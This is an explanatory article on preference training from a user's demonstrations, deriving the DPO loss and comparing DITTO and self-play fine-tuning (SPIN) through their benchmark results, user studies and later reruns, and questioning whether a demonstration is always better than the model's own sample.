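# Ranking demonstrations above model samples: preference training as online imitation learning

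## Demonstrations, samples and preference losses

Preference training from demonstrations fine-tunes a language model that already writes fluently so that it writes the way somebody wants. That person supplies demonstrations, which are prompts paired with replies they wrote, edited or chose as examples. The model generates its own replies to the same prompts, and the training procedure ranks every demonstration above the model's replies and updates the model on those comparisons. As the model changes, it generates new replies, which are again ranked below the demonstrations. DITTO does this with fewer than ten texts from one user, and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does it with thousands of examples.

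Several researchers understand these methods as imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of someone doing it. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) derives DITTO as online imitation learning. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reinterprets SPIN as adversarial imitation, which trains a reward to distinguish demonstrations from model samples and trains the model to score well on that reward.

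### Seven emails

Suppose a user provides seven emails, each paired with the request it answers. Shaikh and colleagues used seven training texts per author in their benchmark tests. Their separate user study shows what such a text can look like. One prompt asked for an email to a friend about a recent film or TV show. OpenAI's GPT-4, which supplied first drafts, wrote a tidy email that recommended *Inception*, praised its visuals and hoped the friend was doing well. The participant discarded nearly all of it and wrote about *Tenet* instead, in one breathless paragraph of slang and capitals, admitting that they had seen it three times and still had no idea what happens in it.

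The model in training then writes ten replies to each of the seven prompts. This gives seventy pairs, each containing one of the user's emails and one written by the model, and the user's email is always marked as preferred. In ordinary preference training, a person reads two replies and picks one. Because this method labels every pair by a fixed rule, nobody has to read the samples, and a few texts can yield many comparisons.

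### The policy and supervised fine-tuning

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a complete reply. A language model gives every possible reply a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and researchers call this distribution the policy, a word from reinforcement learning. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a reply is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

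A sample is a reply drawn from this distribution. We can also treat the user as a distribution, $p_E(y\mid x)$, over the replies they might have written. This distribution is the demonstrator, and the seven emails are seven draws from it.

The plainest way to use the emails is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises their probability by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

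This is maximum likelihood estimation. It uses no model samples and no dispreferred replies, so other replies become less probable only because probabilities must sum to one.

What SFT aims at is easiest to state with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}\right].$$

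The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. With unlimited demonstrations, minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\|\pi)$, because the two differ by a quantity that depends only on the demonstrator. SFT therefore has the right target, and any problem comes from how little we can learn about that target from seven draws.

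### Reward with a penalty for departing

Preference methods start somewhere else. They suppose that a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a reply is, and they look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathcal J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and the KL weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the text on which people trained it, and a policy that chases reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

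This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$\mathcal J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each reply reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

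For example, suppose the model can write only two emails, a generic one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and one in the user's manner with probability 0.1 and reward 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the second email gains a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, and its probability after normalising is about 0.45. Raising that probability to 1 would lower the policy's score to $1-0.5\log 10\approx-0.15$, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.1. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Shaikh and colleagues chose for DITTO, the factor becomes $e^{20}$ and the generic email's probability falls almost to zero. A small $\beta$ therefore lets a modest difference in reward override nearly everything the reference model learned earlier.

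### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A comparison shows which of two replies is better but gives no reward in numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. It takes the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

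One could now fit a reward model to the comparisons and afterwards train a policy to score well on it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does just that. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, merges the two stages. Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

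The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every reply that the model could possibly write. But it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. Put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry model, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and maximise the likelihood of the comparisons. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the result is the DPO loss:

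$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a reply, and no separate network computes it. In the two-email example with $\beta=0.5$, the implicit rewards at the optimum are about 0.75 and −0.25, which have the same gap as the original rewards of 1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. They also prove that every family of such rewards contains exactly one of the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every reply some probability.

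The gradient shows what an update does. A step of training moves the policy in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

averaged over pairs. The bracket pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor in front is a weight. It is one half while the policy still equals the reference model, it approaches one for a pair that the implicit reward puts badly in the wrong order, and it fades towards zero for a pair that is in the right order by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting, it could make the model's text degenerate.

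At $\beta=0.05$, an implicit reward gap of 3 requires the odds of the winner against the loser to rise by a factor of $e^{60}$ over their value under the reference model. Small changes in the probability of each token can produce this increase. The probability of a 300-token email is a product of 300 factors, so raising each by about 22% is enough.

In the original DPO setup, a model writes both replies and a person labels the better one. Training on demonstrations uses the same loss with different pairs. The winner $y_w$ is drawn from the demonstrator $p_E$, and the loser $y_l$, called the negative, is drawn from a distribution $q$ of model-written replies. In the simplest case $q$ is the current policy, so the distribution of negatives changes with every update.

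### The vocabulary of imitation

In imitation learning, the learner never observes a reward and has only a record of what an expert did in various situations. In language modelling, the situation can be taken as the text so far and the action as the next token. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that SFT with the usual logarithmic loss on next tokens is equivalent to behaviour cloning, which is now well known in the field.

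Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward under which the demonstrations would be the best thing to do, then optimises a policy for that reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) explains that an inferred reward can guide learning on text the model itself produced, whereas cloning the expert's actions gives no guidance there. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning, since both infer an objective from human feedback. The label fits even better when the winners are demonstrations, because the seven emails are then the expert's record and the implicit reward is the reward inferred from it.

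The classic argument for training on the model's own text is that errors compound. A cloned policy learns only in situations that the expert reached, so a mistake puts it somewhere unfamiliar, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the worst case: a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. For a 300-token email and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 90 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.3 if errors were independent.

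Errors compound in a similar way in language models, or at least in small ones. Arora and colleagues had a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia and scored it against a fine-tuned GPT-2 that stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the continuation's length. The model made about 61% more errors than it would have without compounding when it always chose its most probable next token, and about 39% more when it sampled from its own distribution.

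Later theory has weakened the general claim. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, need not get worse with length if the model can represent the expert, the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the set of candidate policies is not too complex. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, then showed that when the first condition fails and no available policy matches the expert, the error of next-token training can grow with length even though a good policy exists. Compounding is therefore a risk of SFT under identifiable conditions, and a case for training on samples cannot assume that it occurs.

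With only seven emails, the small sample may be a bigger problem than length. For a model that can represent the expert, the guarantee bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy and the expert by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. This distance never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2. With $n=7$ and $\delta=0.05$, that requires fewer than 55 candidate policies, and a language model has vastly more. Training on seven emails may still work, since a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about emails, but this theorem would not explain why.

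### Where the difficulties lie

If the model improves until nobody can tell its emails from the user's, ranking demonstrations above samples still makes the user's email the winner of every pair. Training might then settle at that point, push the model to exaggerate the user's style, or keep changing the model indefinitely.

The user supplies the winners, but the losing samples could come from the current model, the model before any training, or checkpoints saved in between. A poor sample soon stops affecting training, because its weight in the gradient fades once the model ranks the pair correctly. A good sample continues to have an effect, but it may partly train the model to avoid good emails.

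The model can also overfit. It can lower its loss by making the seven demonstration emails very probable and its other typical outputs less probable, and it could do this by simply reciting the seven. But the user wants a new email in the same style, written in response to a prompt that wasn't in the training data.

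## How DITTO and self-play fine-tuning work

### SPIN, one round at a time

SPIN is the simpler of the two methods. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took a model that had already gone through SFT on a large set of prompts and replies, and tried to improve it further with the same data. They had noticed that the model's replies were still worse than the dataset's. For example, one prompt asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's reply gave no figures and said only that buses had historically been the most popular choice. The fine-tuned model answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up.

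In each round of SPIN, the current model $\pi_t$ first writes one reply to every prompt. Training then minimises the DPO loss, with the dataset's reply as the winner, the model's reply as the loser and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The resulting model, $\pi_{t+1}$, replaces $\pi_t$ as both the sampler and the reference model in the next round.

Because the reference model changes every round, the penalty only covers how far the model has moved since the previous round. Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game in which a new model learns to distinguish the dataset's replies from its predecessor's. Their derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry model, and it allows other convex, decreasing loss functions. With the logistic loss they chose, the computation is the same as DPO's.

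In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also added the previous round's samples to the new ones from the second round on, so half of the negatives came from one checkpoint earlier. These old pairs regain their initial weight in the gradient because replacing the reference model resets the implicit reward to zero for every reply. Suppose a pair has reached an implicit reward gap of 3 by the end of a round, so its weight has fallen to about 0.05. Once the new model becomes the reference, the gap is zero again and the weight returns to 0.5, roughly ten times higher. SPIN therefore trains the model again on comparisons it had already learned, and nothing in the loss keeps the model near where it was before the first round.

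### Four rounds on UltraChat

The starting model was a version of the open model Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from those dialogues and ran four rounds, with two passes through the data in each. They tracked progress on two benchmarks. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, including GSM8k (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores open-ended conversations out of ten.

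| | Leaderboard average | Gain | GSM8k | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |

SPIN raised the model's scores on GSM8k and TruthfulQA by 12 and 11 points, and these two gains account for more than three quarters of the rise in its average score. Its scores on two other tests, of common-sense reasoning and general knowledge, fell by less than a point each.

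The gains shrink every round, which may mean, as Chen and colleagues conclude, that the model was approaching its limit. But they also slowed the training down. They cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds, and in round 4, the final one, they raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, which makes the penalty for departing from the reference fifty times as large. With these settings, the model would change less in round 4 even if it still had a lot to learn.

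On this data, at least, comparisons with fresh samples kept improving the model after SFT had stopped helping. To test whether SPIN's gains came from the extra training rather than the negatives, Chen and colleagues gave the starting model one more pass of plain SFT over all 200,000 dialogues, and its leaderboard average fell from 58.14 to 57.23. In a separate run they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat for three passes, and the second and third added less than one percent. They also found that a longer first round of SPIN could not replace later rounds. Most of the first round's improvement came in its first two passes, and further training on the same samples never matched what the model achieved after sampling again.

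Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with DPO trained on about 62,000 pairs of replies that GPT-4 had ranked. DPO brought the same starting model to an average score of 61.31, and SPIN passed that in its second round. Running DPO on those pairs after SPIN raised the average slightly further, to 64.05.

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to use human data more fully, with no help from a stronger model, but they mention in their description of the data that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the UltraChat dialogues. The demonstrator $p_E$ in this experiment is therefore a stronger language model, and SPIN was teaching a smaller one to write like it. This doesn't affect the comparison with further SFT, since both methods used the same replies. It does change how to interpret the comparison with DPO, because SPIN relied on an OpenAI model to write the replies and DPO relied on one to rank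 them. It is also probably easier for a language model to match another language model than to match a person, so the experiment gives limited evidence about human demonstrators.

The published samples suggest that the student picked up some of the demonstrator's style faster than its caution. After one round, its answer about Southampton began by saying it had no up-to-date statistics, and it contained no percentages. After three rounds, its answer about the economy of the English town of Horsham opened with a similar disclaimer but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to the accounting firm PwC. The dataset's reply to the Horsham question had the disclaimer and no figures.

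### DITTO on seven emails

Shaikh and colleagues, who presented DITTO at ICLR in 2025, designed it for a user who has only a handful of texts and won't be collecting 50,000. They also started from a Mistral 7B model, in this case the Instruct version, which already follows instructions. Training on the seven emails from before goes as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the seven emails with SFT, stopping before it has fitted them completely.
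2. Have the model write ten replies to each of the seven prompts, which gives 70 samples.
3. Take ten gradient steps on the DPO loss with $\beta=0.05$, using about 24 comparisons in each step.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated model, and stop after 40 gradient steps in total.

That makes four rounds of sampling and about 280 samples altogether. In a typical batch of 24 comparisons, about 17 (70%) rank one of the user's emails above a sample from the newest round. About five (20%) are replay comparisons, which rank an email above a sample from an earlier checkpoint. About two (10%) are inter-checkpoint comparisons, which rank a sample from a later checkpoint above one from an earlier checkpoint. Replay and inter-checkpoint comparisons can only start in the second round because the first has no earlier samples.

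Training makes 960 comparisons over 40 steps of 24 each, and one of the seven emails is the winner in roughly 860 of them. Only 280 pairs match an email with a sample for the same prompt, so training uses each pair about three times. Four rounds of ten samples allow 600 inter-checkpoint pairs per prompt, or 4,200 in all, and training uses fewer than a hundred of them. Unlike the other comparisons, these assume that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues saw this happen in most cases but do not guarantee it.

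Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps its reference model frozen. Once the model ranks an email well above an old sample, the implicit reward gap stays large and the pair keeps its low weight, unless later training undoes the ranking. The KL penalty also applies to the model's total drift from its starting point over all four rounds, although the penalty is weak with $\beta$ at 0.05.

It is unclear from the paper whether the frozen reference is the model before or after the brief SFT. In the pseudocode, the reference model is an input that SFT turns into the initial policy, which would make the reference the original Mistral model. But in the text, Shaikh and colleagues write that they do not update the reference model "from the SFT policy", which suggests that the reference is the model after SFT.

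The two readings describe somewhat different training. If the reference is the model after SFT, every implicit reward starts at zero, and the penalty ties the policy to a model that has already learned something from the emails. If the reference is the original model, the emails start with a positive implicit reward. Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of each token by just 0.1. A 300-token email would then start preference training with an implicit reward of $0.05\times300\times0.1=1.5$. The model's own samples would have some implicit reward too, so the initial weights would depend on both. The penalty would also pull the policy back towards the original model's generic assistant style, which the user wanted to avoid.

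### The two methods side by side

| | SPIN | DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50,000 replies from UltraChat | 7 texts per author (4 in the user study) |
| Starting model | Mistral 7B after SFT on 200,000 dialogues | Mistral 7B Instruct after brief SFT on the demonstrations |
| Samples per demonstration | 1 in each round | 10 in each round |
| Rounds of sampling | 4 | 4 |
| Training in each round | 2 passes through the data | 10 gradient steps |
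| Source of negatives | Newest checkpoint; from round 2, half from the one before | Mostly the newest checkpoint, some from all earlier ones |
| Inter-checkpoint comparisons | None | 10% of each batch |
| Reference model | Replaced by the new model every round | Frozen |
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.1, then 5 in the last round | 0.05 |
| Time | About 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs | About 15 minutes on one |

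The loss is the same in both columns, but SPIN's four rounds involve about 11,000 gradient steps, compared with 40 for DITTO. SPIN pairs each demonstration with one or two samples per round, and thousands of other demonstrations can correct anything false the model learns from one of them. With DITTO, the model has to learn everything from the same seven demonstrations. DITTO is fast enough to run separately for each user, although SFT on seven texts takes only two minutes.

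### Twenty authors and a GPT-4 judge

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on texts by 20 authors. Ten were students, whose emails and essays on controversial topics came from the CMCC collection, and ten were journalists, whose news articles came from the CCAT50 collection. Of each author's twelve texts, the researchers used seven for training and split the other five between choosing the settings and the final test.

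The comparison involved seven methods. Four only prompted GPT-4 or Mistral 7B, with either no examples (zero-shot) or all seven training texts (few-shot). The other three, SFT, SPIN and DITTO, trained Mistral 7B. For every pair of outputs, GPT-4 read a text by the real author and picked the output that resembled it more. Shaikh and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, in case GPT-4 favoured whichever text came first.

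| Average win rate (%) | CMCC | CCAT50 |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Few-shot Mistral | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| Zero-shot Mistral | 27.3 | 18.1 |

DITTO has the highest average win rate on both datasets, 77.1% overall. That average covers all six rivals, including two zero-shot ones that nearly every method beats, so it is not DITTO's win rate against SFT. DITTO's average is about 12 points higher than SFT's, but the gap varies a lot between authors. For one CMCC author SFT scored 18% and DITTO 63%, while for another SFT scored 86% and DITTO 79%. Shaikh and colleagues found DITTO's lead statistically significant over every rival except few-shot GPT-4 on CMCC.

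SPIN trails DITTO by about 20 points. (The paper's results section gives the gap as 9.3 points in one sentence, but its table and introduction support 20.) SPIN also does worse than plain SFT on both datasets, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found on UltraChat. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that SPIN's choices, such as replacing the reference model every round, work well on large datasets but hurt performance on small ones. Ranking demonstrations above samples therefore does not alone guarantee an improvement over SFT, and with seven texts the result depends on the details of the method.

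Shaikh and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by giving it pairs of human texts on the same topic, one by the target author and one by somebody else. It chose correctly 82% of the time, so it was wrong in nearly one case in five. If the mistakes are random, they pull every win rate towards 50% and make the differences between methods look smaller than they are. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. For example, GPT-4 might favour its own writing. But it chose the target author over zero-shot GPT-4 in 98.8% of cases, so any such bias cannot be large, and it would have helped DITTO's rivals rather than DITTO.

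Another limitation is that the judge measures resemblance to one particular text. An email can sound like its author but omit the meeting time, and an output may look similar because it happens to make the same points as the target text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a later test of how well prompted models imitate everyday writers, reduces the second problem by giving the model a summary of the target text to write from. This holds the content fixed, so comparisons depend mostly on style.

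### Sixteen people judging their own emails

The user study avoids the artificial judge. Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote four demonstrations, two for each of two tasks, usually by editing a GPT-4 draft. The edits changed a little over 40% of the draft on average. The researchers used the four demonstrations to train one model with SFT and another with DITTO, and as examples in a prompt for GPT-4. Participants could also write and refine their own GPT-4 prompt.

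For the remaining two tasks, participants compared pairs of emails from different methods without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, few-shot GPT-4 51.6%, the participants' own prompts 46.9% and zero-shot GPT-4 27.3%. Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO's lead over each other method is statistically significant.

These percentages come from a small sample. Sixteen people made 20 comparisons each, 320 in total, and each of the five methods appeared in 128. DITTO therefore won 88 comparisons and SFT won 71, but only 32 comparisons were between the two. Each method produced only one email per task, so a single unusually good or bad email affected four of a participant's judgements. Still, this is better evidence than the benchmark of what matters most to users, which is whether they like the output. The participants had written the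 demonstrations themselves and could reject an email for any reason, including reasons unrelated to style.

Even though the participants were experienced prompters with a clear goal, they got slightly better results by showing GPT-4 their emails than by describing what they wanted in their own prompts.

### Later comparisons with DITTO

All of these results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the GPT-4 used as rival and judge is just as old. Researchers still cite the original figures. For example, the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites DITTO's average gain of 19% from the abstract of the 2024 paper. That figure averages over weak and strong rivals. The gain over SFT alone was about 12 points on the benchmark and 13 in the user study.

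The most informative rerun is in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, by Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025). Hyundong Cho had also worked on DITTO. The new method, TICL, uses DITTO's idea without any training. A large model tries to write one of the user's texts, compares its attempt with the original, and explains what it got wrong. The failed attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt as a warning. This amounts to a DITTO comparison in words, with the demonstration ranked above the model's own sample.

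Cho and colleagues used the same two collections and again trained DITTO on Mistral 7B with seven texts per author. They improved the judge by showing GPT-4o five of the author's texts and asking for an explanation before the verdict. On the full set of CMCC authors this raised its accuracy to 89.5%, slightly better than the 85.4% that three human annotators managed on a sample. They then kept only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge recognised most reliably, for whom it was right about 97% of the time. These are the percentages of comparisons that each prompted model won against DITTO:

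| Win rate against DITTO (%) | CMCC | CCAT50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 |

In the 2024 benchmark, few-shot GPT-4 was far behind DITTO on news articles. In this comparison, a newer GPT model given only examples in its prompt beats DITTO three times out of four. The different authors, prompts and judge may explain part of the change. Cho and colleagues also suspect that Claude had seen some of the news articles in its training data, so the CMCC column is more reliable. Claude 3 Sonnet still won by a wide margin on CMCC, without any training on the author's texts.

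Cho and colleagues also compared DITTO's outputs with the human authors' own writing. If the judge could not tell them apart, DITTO would win half the time. It won 25% of comparisons on CMCC and 10% on CCAT50, so its imitations were still easy to recognise. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded and resampled outputs when the fine-tuned Mistral models produced repetitive text or stray formatting markers.

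The prompted models were probably much larger than Mistral 7B, so these results don't show that prompting is a better way to learn from a few demonstrations. When Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B, it worked poorly, and the model kept imitating the examples marked as bad in the prompt. DITTO might therefore still be the better choice for somebody who can only run a small model. A user with access to a strong model had less reason to train a small one, even in 2025.

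*HyPerAlign* (2025) reports mixed results against DITTO for small models. In its method, a language model first writes hypotheses about an author's traits and style, which are then added to the prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, Mistral 7B prompted this way beat DITTO in 92% of comparisons for one CMCC author but only 17.5% for one CCAT50 journalist. Two authors are far too few to rank the methods, and the judge was told to look for traits and personality, which is what the hypotheses describe. But the large difference between the two authors' results is consistent with the 2024 benchmark, where results also varied greatly between authors.

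Comparing DITTO with SFT, using the same model and the same few texts, gives the most direct evidence on the value of negatives. Cho and colleagues left SFT out of their rerun because they considered the question settled by the 2024 paper, so they provide no independent check of that comparison.

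## Whether the demonstration is really better than the sample

Nobody reads the samples in DITTO before they lose, so the labels are only as good as the reasoning behind them. Shaikh and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. The demonstrator maximises the user's reward on average, so $p_E=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$.
2. Every other policy, including the model at any stage of training, therefore scores no higher on average: $\mathbb E_{p_E}[r]\ge\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]$.
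3. We can therefore rank each demonstration above each sample for the same prompt.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by definition, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because it moves from averages to individual emails. Suppose the user writes a careful email, worth 5 to them, 40% of the time, and a hurried one, worth 1, the other 60%. The model always writes a competent email worth 2. The user's emails are better on average, at 2.6, but 60% of the pairs have the wrong label.

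Step 3 follows if we take step 1 literally. If any policy is allowed, the one with the highest average reward always writes the best possible reply to each prompt, since anything weaker would lower its average. No sample could then be better than a demonstration. But people don't always write the best possible reply. It is more plausible that the user's emails are better than the model's on average, by the user's own standards, in which case a sample can sometimes be better than the demonstration and the label can be wrong.

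### From averages to pairs

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that an advantage on average doesn't settle every pair. They reply that the choice works well in practice, that earlier imitation methods made it too, and that the pairwise loss is an upper bound on the loss they would ideally minimise. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex,

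$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb E_{y_w\sim p_E}[r]-\mathbb E_{y_l\sim\pi}[r]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The left side is the loss for ranking whole policies by their average reward, which step 2 justifies. The right side is the loss on individual pairs, which DITTO minimises. A reward that fits the pairs very well must therefore rank the demonstrator above the model on average.

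However, the reward that best fits the pairs may not be the user's reward. In the example above, the user's true reward has a policy-level loss of 0.44 and a pairwise loss of 0.81. It fits the pairs worse than a reward that gives every email the same score, which has a pairwise loss of 0.69. Scaling down the true reward lowers its pairwise loss to 0.65 at best. A reward that scores both of the user's emails far above the model's can bring the loss close to zero, but it ranks the hurried email above a sample that the user would have preferred.

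Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, had already applied Jensen's inequality in this way to a squared loss, in a method for simulated robots. They also tested whether minimising the bound preserves the intended order. They generated random behaviours with a fixed ranking, found the reward that minimised the loss, and counted how many comparisons that reward ordered correctly. With many possible states, it ordered nearly all of them correctly, but the share fell as they ranked more behaviours. DITTO is close to the favourable case because it ranks only five groups of texts (the demonstrations and samples from four checkpoints) among a vast number of possible emails. However, the test assumed that the ranking was correct.

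The labels are always correct if they describe where each email came from instead of how good it is, because in every pair the user supplied one email and the model wrote the other. Chen and colleagues derive SPIN from a game about telling the two sources apart, so their derivation doesn't assume that the user's email is better. The goal is then to write as the user does, including hurried emails as often as the user writes them. Shaikh and colleagues aim for what the user would like best, which requires the labels to be right about which email is better.

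### Pairs that strain the premise

The published demonstrations include two hurried emails by one of the DITTO paper's authors. The prompt asked for an email telling students there would be no seminar next week, but both emails say there is no seminar *this* week, and one adds "See you next week!" A fluent sample that named the right week would be more useful to the students, but DITTO would rank it below the demonstrations.

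Informality doesn't necessarily make a demonstration worse than the sample. The same author invited lab mates to a social with the words "EYE SCREAM", and if that was how they wanted to sound, a polished sample would not have been better. The reward represents the user's preferences, so ranking the demonstration higher is wrong only if the user would have chosen the sample.

For some texts we have direct evidence of what the user would choose. The participants in the user study saw a GPT-4 draft and could have kept it, so when they rewrote it they presumably preferred their own version. But the losing samples in training come from a Mistral model that has already learned from the demonstrations, and nobody asked the participants to compare their emails with those samples.

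The labels probably become less reliable as the model improves. Shaikh and colleagues' judge almost never picked zero-shot GPT-4 over the real author, but Cho and colleagues' judge picked a trained DITTO model over the author in up to a quarter of comparisons. Both judges assessed resemblance, so their choices only roughly indicate how often a user would prefer the sample.

Suppose a sample is exactly as good as the demonstration. If the two texts are identical, the two terms of the DPO gradient cancel and the pair has no effect. If they differ, training makes a good email less probable, and the implicit reward learns to favor the demonstration even though the user's own reward is the same for both.

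A pair can also differ in topic more than in quality. The participant who wrote about *Tenet* replaced a draft about *Inception*, and a model in training might well write about *Inception* too. The comparison doesn't show whether the user's email ranked higher because of its slang, its honesty about being confused or its choice of film. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because ten samples about ten other films would all rank below the same email about *Tenet*. A second demonstration about another film, or demonstrations for other prompts, would help because the topic would change while the style stayed the same.

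When Shaikh and colleagues asked the DITTO model trained on this participant's emails for an email about a recipe, it wrote a chatty message about lentil bolognese, with double exclamation marks and no mention of time travel. This is a single published sample, but it shows that the model can learn a participant's style without also copying the topic.

### Four demonstrations against 500 labelled pairs

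If fixed labels are sometimes wrong, the user could label pairs of samples instead. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this, one of them wrote four demonstrations (including the two about the seminar) and labelled 500 pairs of samples from Mistral 7B. They trained one model with DITTO on the four demonstrations and others with ordinary DPO on up to 500 labelled pairs, then compared their outputs in 20 pairs.

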